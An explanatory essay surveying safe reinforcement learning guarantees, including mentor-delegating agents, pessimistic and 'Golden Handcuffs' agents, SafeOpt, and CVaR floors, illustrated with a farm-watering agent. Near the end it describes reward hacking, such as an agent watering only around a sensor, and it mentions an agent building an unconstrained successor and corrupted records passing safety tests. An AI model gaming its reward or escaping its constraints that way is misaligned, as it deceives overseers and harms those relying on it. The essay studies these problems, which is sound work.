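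The theorem assumes that the true environment offers no way to collect almost the maximum reward forever, because an agent that had found one would have no reason to look further. The theorem also doesn't specify when the disaster happens, and it applies only to agents that treat every computable environment as possible. If the agent knew that a fourth opening must have much the same effect as the third, it could rule out the environment with the sudden jackpot.

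An agent can also give up the guarantee. AIXI, an idealised agent that averages over all computable environments and maximises expected reward, may stop exploring permanently. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simpler Bayesian agent that has two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until an unknown start date and 1 from then on, with a 50% chance that the date never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the outset is worth 0.59, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the chance that it will ever give a reward falls to 1 in 103. Another try is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent sticks with the safe action and may miss the higher reward.

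### Building up from a safe baseline

Kosoy (2019) points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that most known regret bounds either require episodes or exclude traps. Bayesian planning doesn't solve the problem either, because with traps, finding the policy with the best average result across a list of hypotheses is NP-hard, and even that policy may fail badly in the true environment.

Some problems with traps are still learnable, because safe experiments can reveal where the traps are. Suppose the agent knows that measuring the salt in the valve's pipe is safe whether or not the water is clean. The measurement rules out one hypothesis. If the water is clean, the agent can add opening the valve to its list of actions known to be safe, and use the longer list to plan further experiments. The list grows much like SafeOpt's safe region, but the agent doesn't need to assume that similar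 actions have similar effects, because it uses data to eliminate hypotheses.

An agent needs a safe baseline to start from. People learn much of theirs from other people, who have already found out which berries are poisonous. It also helps that random local actions rarely do permanent damage to the whole world. An artificial agent could get its baseline by imitating people, or by quantilization, which means choosing at random among the better actions a person might plausibly take. It could also ask a mentor while it is learning.

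### Delegating to a sane advisor

In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can hand any decision to a mentor. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) calls the mentor an advisor and requires her to be "sane", meaning that she never takes an action that permanently lowers the long-run average reward still achievable, and that in every state she has at least some fixed chance of taking a nearly optimal action.

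The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing an environment and how the advisor would behave in it. At regular intervals it picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and plans as if that hypothesis were true. It takes a planned action only if, under every hypothesis still on the list, the advisor might take that action too. If it can't find such an action, it delegates to the advisor. In that case the hypotheses differ on what the advisor is likely to do, so her choice is evidence about which one is true. This limits how often the agent has to delegate.

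If night watering is best but the agronomist does it only one day in twenty, the agent can learn from her that it is safe and then do it every night. The agent can therefore outperform its advisor. Kosoy proves that regret against the best possible policy over T steps is of order T^(3/4). Ignoring constants, regret is 10% of the maximum possible reward after 10,000 steps and 1% after 100 million.

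The old valve shows how demanding the assumption about the advisor is. A sane advisor never opens the valve if it leads to brine, but has to open it sometimes if it leads to clean water, because nothing else is close to optimal. The agronomist can be sure of meeting both conditions only if she already knows what the valve does. Kosoy acknowledges that the assumption is unrealistic for people and makes the theory unsuitable for an AI meant to prevent catastrophes that its advisor can't.

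The theory also covers "corrupt" states, in which the advisor and the reward signal are both no longer reliable. The regret bound still holds if the advisor never takes an action that could lead from a sound state to a corrupt one, and if the agent can act nearly optimally without entering a corrupt state. The version in Kosoy's 2019 paper covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and the user has to choose its settings in advance to match how heavily the agent will discount future rewards.

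### Planning for the worst plausible model

If we don't assume the mentor knows a near-optimal action, the agent can aim to match her performance instead of the best policy's. Cohen and colleagues take this approach with an agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to the mentor. Mentee hands her control more often when it expects to learn more from watching her. Because the total amount to learn is finite, the probability of handing over control falls to zero, while Mentee's performance comes to match or exceed the mentor's. In a simple simulated environment with a weak mentor, Mentee outperformed both her and several asymptotically optimal agents.

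*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) makes the agent itself cautious. The agent keeps the most probable environment models, adding them in order until their total probability exceeds a chosen level β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models.

Suppose the agent gives a 60% probability to clean water, 36% to the valve doing nothing and 4% to brine. With β = 0.95, the first two possibilities total 96%, which exceeds β, so the agent ignores brine and may open the valve. With β = 0.97, they fall short, so brine stays in the set and opening the valve has a pessimistic value of 0.

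At each step, the agent randomly draws a model of the environment and a model of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get. It asks the mentor to choose the action if that amount exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if every policy has a pessimistic value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of asking falls to zero.

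Their safety theorem covers unprecedented events, including ones that nobody has described to the agent. For any event E, imagine a copy of the true environment in which all rewards are zero once E has happened. As long as E hasn't happened, this copy predicts the data exactly as well as the truth does, so the data can't discredit it. If β is high enough, the copy stays in the agent's model set and makes causing E look worthless. With w as the copy's prior probability, the chance that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most

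(1−β) / w.

If w is one in a million, limiting this chance to 1% requires β = 0.99999999. Letting the mentor act first lowers the required β. If the data from that period raise the copy's probability to one in a thousand, β = 0.99999 is enough. The agent's models must also be complex enough to detect E. If the mentor would never open the valve, E can be defined as opening it, and the agent then probably never opens it either.

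The agent is cautious, but it doesn't simply imitate its mentor. Suppose the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads and tails, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives 0.5. The agent provably ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however high β is.

The theorems don't establish how long the agent takes to match its mentor. Cohen and Hutter note that traps make ordinary regret bounds impossible in environments as general as theirs.

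### Limiting both the damage and the questions

An agent can't ask an expensive mentor for help at every step. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study how rarely an agent can consult its mentor and still avoid disaster in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding it altogether. An agent that is 99.9% safe in each round has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 rounds. A low average risk is therefore not enough, and the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor has to go to zero as the number of rounds grows.

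The agent never sees the payoffs, only whether a catastrophe occurred. It learns only from the mentor's answers, which it has to apply to new situations. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization", which means that copying what the mentor did in a similar situation adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two situations. If the agronomist chose a short watering at a soil moisture of 0.30, the agent can choose the same at 0.31 for an extra risk of at most 0.01L.

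They first prove that this assumption is not enough on its own. Suppose soil moisture is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, L is 1, and the range is divided into 10,000 small sections. In each section, one of two actions is completely safe and the other carries a risk of up to 0.00005. Which one is safe changes unpredictably from section to section. If the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds, it learns about at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest. It guesses wrong about 450,000 times. Each mistake adds only a tiny risk, but together they reduce its chance of avoiding catastrophe to about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to avoid it.

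The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The algorithm in Plaut and colleagues' paper assigns a weight to every policy in the class, or in an approximation of it, and reduces the weight of policies that fail to predict the mentor's answers. In each round it chooses a policy according to weight and proposes that policy's action. It asks the mentor in a small random share of rounds, and also whenever she has never chosen the proposed action in a similar enough situation. Learning keeps the number of mistakes low, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the damage from each one. Both the total extra risk and the share of rounds in which the agent asks provably go to zero as the number of rounds grows.

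These results don't cover ordinary reward. An agent could avoid catastrophe and still water badly, and the 2024 paper leaves open whether an algorithm can also guarantee high reward when nothing ever resets. The following year, Plaut and colleagues showed that nearly the same algorithm can. If the maximum reward is 1 per step, and the agent's total extra risk of departing from the mentor's path for the worse is 3% over a million steps, it loses at most about 30,000 points. The extra risk shrinks as the period gets longer, so the average loss per step goes to zero. The algorithm never uses the rewards, so it cannot discover that the mentor's policy could be improved.

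The agent's regret and the number of questions it asks depend heavily on how many features describe a situation. With n features, both are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T steps. Ignoring constants, over a million steps the agent asks about 3% of the time with one feature and 53% of the time with ten.

### Golden Handcuffs

Ordinary reward maximisers gamble on unknown actions because they might gain a lot. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that is cautious because it believes it has a lot to lose. Actual rewards are between 0 and 1 per step, but the agent's prior beliefs allow rewards as low as −L, where L is a large number. As the agent gets used to rewards near 1, it becomes reluctant to try anything that might lead to −L.

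Like AIXI, the agent considers every environment that a program could describe and gives shorter programs more weight. It normally follows the policy with the highest expected value, where value is a discounted average of future rewards on the same scale as a single reward. If the highest expected value is −1 or less, a mentor chooses the next action.

A simplified, one-shot decision shows what this threshold does. Suppose L is 99, and an action leads to −99 with probability p and to at most 1 otherwise. Then

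value ≤ (1−p) · 1 + p · (−99) = 1 − 100p.

If the value is above −1, then 100p is less than 2, so p is below 2%. An action with a 5% chance of disaster has a value of at most −4, so it triggers the mentor. If the worst possible reward were 0, the same action could have a value of 0.95 and might look attractive. With L = 999, the limit on p falls from 2% to 0.2%.

The 2% is the agent's own estimate of the risk, so it is only as accurate as the agent's beliefs. It also applies to each decision separately, so an agent that took 50 independent gambles at 1.9% each would have a 62% chance of losing at least one.

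#### The schedule for mentor-led exploration

An agent this cautious could overlook a good strategy that its mentors know. It therefore lets a randomly chosen mentor take over from time to time, even when it sees no danger. At step t, it starts such a period with probability t^(−1/3), and the period lasts ln t / (6(1−γ)) steps. The periods get longer because some strategies pay off only after a while, and they get rarer because the agent has less to learn. With γ = 0.9, the schedule is roughly as follows:

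| Step | Chance of starting a mentor period | Length of the period | Share of steps under a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 12 steps | 56% |
| 1 million | 1% | 23 steps | 19% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 35 steps | 3% |

Over the agent's whole life, the value threshold brings in a mentor at most L/(1−γ) times ln(1/w) times in expectation, where w is the prior probability of the true environment. If the shortest description of that environment is 100 bits long and L is 99, the bound is about 69,000 steps.

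Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent learns to compete with the best of its mentors. For any fixed tolerance, the number of steps among the first T on which it falls short of that mentor by more than the tolerance grows at most slightly faster than T^(2/3). When T is one million, T^(2/3) is 10,000, or 1% of the steps. The pessimistic agent has no comparable rate.

However, the constants in the bound are very large. With two equally likely mentors, L = 99 and the same 100-bit environment, the main term of the bound on the total squared shortfall is about 11 million times T^(2/3). Since the squared shortfall can't exceed 1 per step, this term alone makes the bound uninformative for the first 10²¹ steps. The agent may learn much faster in practice, but the theorem doesn't show that it does.

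#### The safety theorem

The agent's beliefs always include environments in which everything is normal until some event E happens, after which every reward is −L. The agent can't rule out such an environment before E happens. If a short program can recognise E, the environment also has a short description, so the agent gives it a substantial probability. The agent then considers it too risky to cause E, so it avoids doing so or hands control to a mentor.

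Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

the agent's own reward-maximising policy is never the first to cause E. Only a mentor can be. The constant C depends on the programming language but not on the event. If no mentor would ever open the valve, and "the valve is open" has a short enough description, the agent never opens it. The guarantee is certain, whereas the corresponding theorem for the pessimistic agent holds only with high probability.

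A larger L extends the protection to later occurrences. If L is 1,000 times the required minimum, the mentors must have caused E 36 times before the agent's own policy can cause it. If E happens for the first time anyway, the agent immediately hands control to a mentor, who can shut it down.

Protecting against more complicated events requires a much larger L, because each additional bit in an event's description doubles the L needed. Even if C were zero, L = 99 would cover only events with descriptions of six bits or fewer, and a 20-bit event would need an L of about a million. The main term of the performance bound grows with the square of L, so raising L from 99 to a million makes that term about 100 million times larger. Ebtekar and Cohen say that experiments are needed to determine whether some setting gives enough safety and performance for real tasks.

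The agent can't distinguish good unprecedented events from bad ones. If the mentors have never produced a record harvest, a record harvest may count as a simple unprecedented event, and the agent would then have to avoid it. The mentors must also act safely in situations they didn't create, since they may take over from the agent or another mentor. And the agent might build a successor without its safety constraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

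### How these guarantees differ from a floor

A performance floor usually applies from the first episode, whereas the mentor theorems limit how far the agent eventually falls behind a person or a policy. If the agronomist averages 6, an agent that eventually matches her will average about 6 or more, but it may first spend thousands of episodes below 5.4.

The safety theorems for the pessimistic agent and Golden Handcuffs rule out events that the mentors never cause, but they too set no limit on how low scores can fall. The agronomist sometimes overwaters, so an agent that overwaters more often than she does may lower the harvest without causing any new kind of event.

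A policy can also meet the floor and still do permanent damage. If it scores 7 in an episode but opens the valve to the brine in the last step, it meets a floor of 5.4 for that episode, but every later episode scores 0. The proofs for fixed-length episodes exclude this case by assuming that each episode starts from the same conditions.

The performance theorems also differ in where the comparison with the mentor or the best policy begins:

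| | Compared with | Starting from | Proven rate over T steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegative reinforcement learning | The best policy | The beginning | Regret of order T^(3/4) |
| Pessimistic agent | One mentor | The agent's current position | None |
| Asking for help (2025) | One mentor | The beginning | Regret of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
| Golden Handcuffs | The best of several mentors | The agent's current position | A clear shortfall on about T^(2/3) steps |

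If the comparison starts from the agent's current position, an agent whose field is full of brine only has to do as well as a mentor would with the same field. Only the safety theorem gives the pessimistic agent and Golden Handcuffs any protection against traps.

### What engineers can use

Golden Handcuffs can't run on any computer, because calculating its beliefs exactly would require knowing what every possible program eventually does. The pessimistic agent is practical only with a very simple set of models. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that neural networks may approximate their agent's preference for simple explanations well enough to make a version of it feasible, but they haven't built one.

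The algorithm from Plaut and colleagues is computable, but they say it isn't ready for practical use. The number of questions it asks is one obstacle. It also requires a slow calculation over the whole class of policies and a perfect measure of how similar two situations are. Recognising unfamiliar situations reliably is still a major open problem.

Engineers could still borrow parts of these designs, such as asking for help in unfamiliar situations or treating an unknown outcome as a possible large loss. But they would lose the guarantees, which depend on the agent giving enough weight to every relevant danger. Suppose a neural network assigns brine a probability of 0.1%. A possible loss of 99 then lowers the value of opening the valve by only about 0.1, far too little to make the agent ask the mentor for help. If the network doesn't represent brine, raising L makes no difference.

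## What happens when the expert's number is wrong?

The failure probability δ doesn't include the chance that the agronomist's number is wrong. The effect of an error depends on whether her number is too high or too low and on how the algorithm uses it.

Conservative UCB, the bandit algorithm from Wu and colleagues, uses the expert's estimate to set the required total, credit each baseline round, and judge whether an alternative is better. The basic version never updates this estimate from observed scores.

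### Too low or too high

Suppose the present controller really averages 6 and α is 0.1, so the farmer wants an average of at least 5.4.

If the agronomist says 4, the agent needs to average only 3.6 per episode. Suppose the best alternative watering program averages 5. The agent mistakes it for an improvement because it believes the current controller is worth 4, and it may run the new program forever. The promise holds, because 5 is more than 3.6, but the farm earns a sixth less than before. If the best alternative averaged 8 instead, the agent would eventually find it, and the low estimate would do harm only while the agent was learning.

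If the expert says 8, the agent needs 7.2 points per episode, which is more than the controller can average. After 100 controller episodes, the agent calculates a surplus of 80 points, but it actually has only about 600 of the required 720. It doesn't detect the shortfall because it counts 8 points for each of those episodes, whatever the controller scored. It may also abandon a program that averages 7, because it rates the controller at 8.

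Even so, an estimate of 8 protects 90% of the controller's true performance. Let m be the expert's number, N₀ the number of controller episodes among the first t, and S the sum of the lower bounds for all the other episodes. The algorithm checks that N₀m + S ≥ (1−α)tm, or, after dividing by m,

N₀ + S/m ≥ (1−α)t.

The farmer wants this to hold with the true value, 6, in place of m. If m is above 6, S/6 is at least as large as S/m, so the farmer's condition holds whenever the algorithm's does. This argument needs S to be non-negative, which it is if rewards are never negative. If m is below 6, S/m is larger than S/6, so the algorithm's condition can hold when the farmer's fails.

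The table shows the effect when the agent keeps testing programs that it knows earn 3 points.

| Expert's estimate | Required per episode | Controller episodes per test | Real average | Share of the controller's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 80% |
| 6 | 5.4 | 4 | 5.4 | 90% |
| 8 | 7.2 | 5.25 | 5.52 | 92% |

When a program's lower bound is zero, the agent needs nine controller episodes per test, whatever the expert's estimate. A low estimate therefore does harm only once the agent has enough data to raise a program's lower bound above zero.

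If the farmer instead sets the floor separately, for instance because the farm's debts require an average of 5.4, overestimating becomes the danger. An estimate of 8 makes each controller episode appear to add 2.6 points to the exploration budget, when it really adds 0.6. The agent could then run 13 worthless programs for every 27 controller episodes, and the farm would average 4.05. An estimate of 4 would be safe, but the agent would never build up a budget to try anything new.

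The cautious estimate is therefore low when the floor is fixed and high when the floor is a fraction of the baseline. An agronomist needs to know how the algorithm will use her number before she can choose a cautious one.

### Testing the number on fallback episodes

Each full episode with the controller gives the farmer a measurement to compare with the estimate. If n independent scores lie between 0 and 10 and their true average is at least 6, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of an observed average below 6 − ε to

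exp(−2nε²/100).

This chance is 5% when ε = 10 · √(ln 20 / (2n)). After 100 episodes, ε is about 1.2, so an observed average below about 4.8 refutes "at least 6" at the 5% level. After 1,000 episodes, an average below about 5.6 is enough.

An estimate that passes the test may still be wrong. If the controller really averages 5, its first 100 scores will usually average more than the threshold of 4.8. The farmer needs about 600 episodes to have a 95% chance of catching the error. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable scores possible, so a test that uses the observed variation can catch an error much sooner. With a standard deviation of 1, the threshold after 100 episodes is about 5.84 under a normal approximation.

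Checking after every episode would make a false alarm more likely, since each check could trigger one by chance. The farmer could instead plan ten checks and allow each a 0.5% chance of error, which lowers the threshold after 1,000 episodes from 5.6 to about 5.5.

The test can't refute an estimate that is too low, because "at least 4" is true of a controller that averages 6. But the farmer can use the same data to find a better estimate. If 1,000 scores average 6, the farmer can conclude with 95% confidence that the controller's true average is at least 5.6. A separate calculation gives an upper bound of 6.4 at the same confidence. To protect 90% of the controller's true performance, the farmer can safely set the floor at 90% of this upper bound.

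These calculations depend on the agent continuing to run the controller. With an estimate of 4, it may soon switch to the program worth 5 and collect no more data on the controller. With an estimate of 8, it falls back to the controller often, so evidence against the estimate builds up quickly. When the floor is a fraction of the baseline, underestimating is therefore both the more harmful error and the one that produces less data. The farmer can keep collecting data by running the controller in every tenth episode. If the new policy averages 8, these checks lower the average score by 0.2 points per episode.

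Fallback episodes can also be unrepresentative. If the agent mostly returns to the controller in dry weeks, the average score from those episodes will understate the controller's usual performance. If the controller takes over halfway through an episode, the score partly reflects the agent's earlier actions.

Drift causes a different problem. Suppose the controller averages 7 for 500 episodes, then 5 for the next 500 after the climate changes. The average over all 1,000 episodes is about 6, so the estimate passes. The last 100 scores average about 5, which is usually too high to refute the estimate. A test on the latest 500 episodes would detect the change, but typically only after about 390 episodes in the new climate.

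*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) describes two main ways to deal with outdated data. An engineer can build assumptions about how conditions will change into the model, or discard old data through resets or a sliding window. The first approach can work better if the assumptions are right, but engineers don't always have reliable information to base them on.

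### Asking for a range and scoring the expert

Before the farm has any fallback episodes to test, the farmer can look at how well the agronomist has judged similar quantities. Roger Cooke's "classical model" is a method of structured expert elicitation that scores such judgements. An analyst asks each expert for three figures instead of one: the values she thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Each expert also answers calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. On the farm, these could be about the average scores of similar controllers in neighbouring fields.

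The calibration score measures how plausible the expert's pattern of hits and misses would be if her probabilities were accurate. Cooke's method gives more weight to well-calibrated experts who give narrow ranges. An expert whose calibration score is below a chosen cut-off gets no weight, however narrow her ranges are.

Suppose the agronomist answers 20 calibration questions, and the truth falls below her 5% figure on four of them. If her probabilities were accurate, we would expect this on one question, and the chance of it happening on four or more would be only 1.6%. The farmer should therefore not treat her 5% figure for the controller as a lower bound with 95% confidence.

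If the expert is well calibrated, her 5% figure suits a fixed floor, and her 95% figure suits a floor set as a fraction of the controller's performance. The farmer also has to add the chance that the expert is wrong to the chance that the algorithm fails. If each chance is 5%, the guarantee has up to a 10% chance of failing.

The farmer can improve the estimate by asking several experts, defining the quantity exactly and showing them how accurate their earlier answers were. The question "How well does the controller do?" is too vague, because one expert may picture a normal year and another a drought. An expert who has estimated average scores accurately may still be unable to judge the more abstract quantities that some algorithms require.

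### A smoothness bound that nobody can verify

SafeOpt, which explores settings near those it knows to be safe, needs more than a floor and a safe starting point. Its confidence intervals extend β standard deviations on either side of the model's prediction, where

β = B + a term for noise and δ.

B is an upper bound on the score function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). This norm measures how irregular the function is relative to the chosen model, and is generally larger when the function has more bumps or steeper ones. If the true norm is 10 and the engineer enters 2.5 for B, every interval is too narrow by 7.5 standard deviations on each side.

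In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues argue that engineers currently have no way to derive B from the knowledge they realistically have in practice. An agronomist might be able to judge how much the score changes when she turns the dial by one unit, but she can't work out the norm from her experience with crops. Choosing a very large B isn't a solution either, because the intervals may then be too wide for the algorithm to explore at all.

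The experiment tested SafeOpt on 100 random functions, each with a norm of 10. Each version ran 10,000 times on each function, with 20 trials per run. Where the algorithm calculated β from B, δ was 0.01.

| Version | Did not start | Runs with a safety violation | Violations on the worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed β = 2 | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| B = 2.5 (too low) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
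| B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| B = 20 (too high) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

Final performance is measured as a share of the distance from the safety threshold to the best possible score. SafeOpt guarantees a failure rate of at most 1% on every function that meets its assumptions. With B = 2.5, the average violation rate was below 1%, but on the worst function it was over 13%. The common shortcut of setting β to 2 did even worse. With the correct B there were no violations, but nearly a third of the runs did not start.

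LoSBO is the remedy that Fiedler and colleagues propose. It uses only a limit L on how fast the score can change and a limit E on the noise in each measurement. After observing a score y at one setting, it accepts another setting if

y − E − L · distance ≥ F.

This is SafeOpt's rule with y − E in place of the model's lower bound. If both limits are correct, noise can raise the observed score by at most E, so every setting the algorithm tries is certain to have a true average of at least F. The algorithm uses the statistical model only to choose which safe setting to try next, so errors in the model can slow learning but can't make it unsafe.

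LoSBO would work poorly on the farm because the weather makes scores noisy. With F = 6, L = 2 and a score of 7.5, the agent can move the dial by 0.25 units if E is 1, and not at all if E is 2. SafeOpt can narrow its intervals by repeating a trial, but in LoSBO a repeat helps only if the new score is higher. In the main experiments, the noise was at most 0.01. Fiedler and colleagues also calculated L from the true function, which a real user wouldn't know, and increased it by 10%. They have no proof that LoSBO always explores well, and they suspect it doesn't in some unusual cases.

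*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) repeats the criticism of SafeOpt and concludes that users can't currently ensure its safety in practice while it relies on a norm bound. Several researchers have since tried to estimate the norm or do without it.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) estimates the norm from data. Its algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the observed scores and sets B close to the largest of their norms. The estimate was too low in 2 of 200 tests. On a test function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt caused violations when the user guessed 1 and failed to find the optimum in the available trials when the user guessed 25. The new algorithm found the optimum safely. It also tuned the controller of a real pendulum over 30 trials without a violation.

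The proof assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is itself a form of prior knowledge. If the farm's scores drop sharply at some dial setting and the random functions rarely have such drops, the estimate of the norm may be too low. Even if the assumption holds, their settings guarantee only about an 89% probability of safety, with 99% confidence.

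*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) presents a later method that doesn't need the norm. The method draws random functions that fit the data and uses their lowest and highest values at each setting as bounds. The functions can include sudden jumps, which SafeOpt's models handle badly. For 100 dial settings, a 5% failure probability and 99% confidence, the formula requires about 4,700 functions, which a computer can easily generate. But the guarantee still holds only if the true function comes from the same distribution as the random ones. The method also tuned a real pendulum without a violation.

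Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, measure a function on finer and finer grids. The norm of the curve fitted to these measurements never exceeds the true norm and approaches it as the grid gets finer. Their method uses the speed of convergence to estimate the limit. In 16 tests with a known norm, the estimated upper bound was within about 0.5% of the true norm. In one test it was very slightly too low, so it is not a strict bound. The method needs safe, noise-free measurements across the whole range, and the tests used up to 513 points in one dimension and 6,561 in two. It suits functions that an engineer can compute, but on the farm it would mean trying every unsafe setting first. Wenzel and colleagues note that the problem still has no general solution.

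Another approach, from *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023), makes no assumption about the function's shape but accepts some safety violations, at a rate the user can set low but not to zero. A rate of 5% would mean about one unsafe trial in 20, which may be acceptable on a farm but not to the owner of a single expensive drone.

According to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, most applications still use a fixed β, such as 2 or 3. The review cites one application where wrong model settings led to safety violations. It also notes that L is hard to determine, and suggests estimating it in a simulator or through a sensitivity analysis, which measures how strongly the result depends on each setting. Vignola and colleagues' safety proof for SBSRL also assumes a known norm bound.

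### Learning with advice that may be wrong

When bad advice only slows learning, an agent can find out which advice to follow by trying it. *Constraint Sampling Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Theocharous and colleagues, 2022) lets experts propose several restrictions on the agent's actions, any of which may rule out the best policy. For example, research suggests that people like varied film recommendations, but it doesn't show how many genres a system should offer, or over how many recommendations.

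The CSRL algorithm trains a separate learner under each restriction and can include one with no restriction. Before each episode, it adds a bonus to the average scores of learners that have had few trials, then picks the learner with the highest total. All the learners can then use the data from that episode.

CSRL drops a learner if three conditions hold:

- The learner's value estimates have almost stopped changing.
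- Another learner has a higher average score.
- A less restricted learner, which may take all the same actions and more, is still active.

Suppose one learner may water only at night and another may water at any time. If the night-only learner has settled at 6.5 and the unrestricted one averages 7, CSRL drops the night-only learner. If that was a mistake, the unrestricted learner can still discover that watering only at night is best.

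Mu and colleagues prove that CSRL eventually uses at least one learner that allows the best policy more often than it uses any learner that rules that policy out. The proof assumes that every learner settles on a policy and that those allowing the best policy find it. In simulations of film recommendations, teaching, HIV treatment and a lunar landing, CSRL learned good policies faster than the other methods tested.

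CSRL doesn't guarantee a performance floor, and the paper distinguishes CSRL's restrictions from safety constraints. The agent can detect an unnecessary restriction because another learner scores higher without it. Testing a safety limit this way would mean breaking it, and if the limit was necessary, the agent would find out only after causing harm.

### Errors in the records

Errors in the records can also mislead the expert, or the tests for new policies that Thomas and colleagues developed. In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Ozisik and Thomas (2020) consider an attacker who alters the data to do as much damage as possible. They find that some of these methods are extremely sensitive to even a few corrupted records. They also list ordinary errors and missing entries among the problems the guarantees don't cover.

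Importance sampling can give a few false records a large effect. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, the floor is 0.54, and a new policy's true value is 0.40. The farmer has 10,000 recorded episodes, and the test caps each weighted score at 20. If the weighted scores have a standard deviation of 2, the lower bound is about 0.33, and the policy correctly fails the test.

Now suppose 125 of the records falsely show excellent results for actions the new policy favours, and each counts as 20. The lower bound rises to about 0.55, and the policy passes. Changing 125 of the 10,000 scores could raise an unweighted average by at most 0.0125.

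Lowering δ does little to prevent this. Ozisik and Thomas propose an algorithm that is more robust to corrupted data, and demonstrate it on a small grid and a simulation of diabetes treatment. A farmer can also check a sample of the records against an independent source, such as the water meter, before running the test.

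## Does staying above the floor mean the agent does what people want?

An agent can stay above the floor and still do serious harm, even if the agronomist's number is right and every assumption in the proof holds. The floor applies to the agent's average score, so it allows rare disasters. The score may also leave out something the farmer cares about.

### Rare disasters behind a good average

Suppose that in each episode a new watering policy has a 99% chance of scoring 7 and a 1% chance of ruining the farm and scoring 0. Its average is 6.93, well above the floor F of 5.4, but the chance of ruin within 100 episodes is 63%. The average barely reflects this risk because the scale stops at 0, so ruin lowers an episode's score by only 7 points. The policy would fall below the floor only if ruin scored less than −153. Golden Handcuffs relies on a large possible loss of this kind.

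A floor can instead apply to the worst outcomes. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst x% of episodes, for a chosen x. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses the worst 10%. In its example, a policy has no safety cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of the other 10. Its mean cost of 10 is within the budget of 25, but its CVaR is 100.

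The rarer the failure, the smaller the share of worst episodes that CVaR should average. The worst 10% of the farm's episodes average 6.3, because nine out of ten of them are ordinary episodes that score 7, so the policy still passes. The worst 4% average 5.25, and the policy fails. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) instead limits the probability of failure directly. A rule that at most 0.5% of episodes may score below 3 would reject the policy, but it would treat scores of 2.9 and 0 as equally bad, whereas CVaR distinguishes them.

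Tail floors need a lot of data. It takes 299 episodes without ruin to show with 95% confidence that the chance of ruin is below 1%. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) uses extreme value theory, which extrapolates from moderately bad outcomes to very bad ones. That may work for increasingly severe droughts, but data from moderately dry seasons is little help in predicting a disaster with a separate cause, such as brine from the old valve.

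Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard safe-learning algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks. In all nine combinations they report, the worst tenth of episodes had costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Eight of the nine also exceeded the budget on average, so those eight failed to meet even the ordinary constraint. The exception, which used CPO, had a mean cost of 19 but averaged 139 in its worst tenth of episodes, and collected only about a ninth of the best algorithm's reward.

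Tetteh and Fleming tried stronger constraints, including some based on CVaR, on navigation tasks, but reward fell close to zero before the worst episodes came within the budget. In two simulated running tasks, several methods controlled the worst episodes and kept the reward high. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that an agent can meet a limit on its worst episodes without losing much reward when it can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding.

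A language model can also meet a limit on average harm while still giving harmful answers. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) describes this as "safety compensation", in which the negative costs of harmless answers offset the positive costs of harmful ones. If 90 answers cost −1 each and 10 cost 5 each, the average is −0.4, which meets a limit of zero. In the paper's experiments, training such a model on the average did not make it safer, but training it against each harmful answer did.

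### When the score misses what people value

Suppose the farm's reward comes from a single moisture sensor. The agent could water only the ground around the sensor and score 9 while most of the crop dries out. Every guarantee about the score would still hold. The agronomist's estimate would not reveal this problem, because the sensor's reading matches the crop's condition when the present controller waters the whole field.

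*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy. A proxy reward correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy, so the base policy's true reward is a kind of performance floor.

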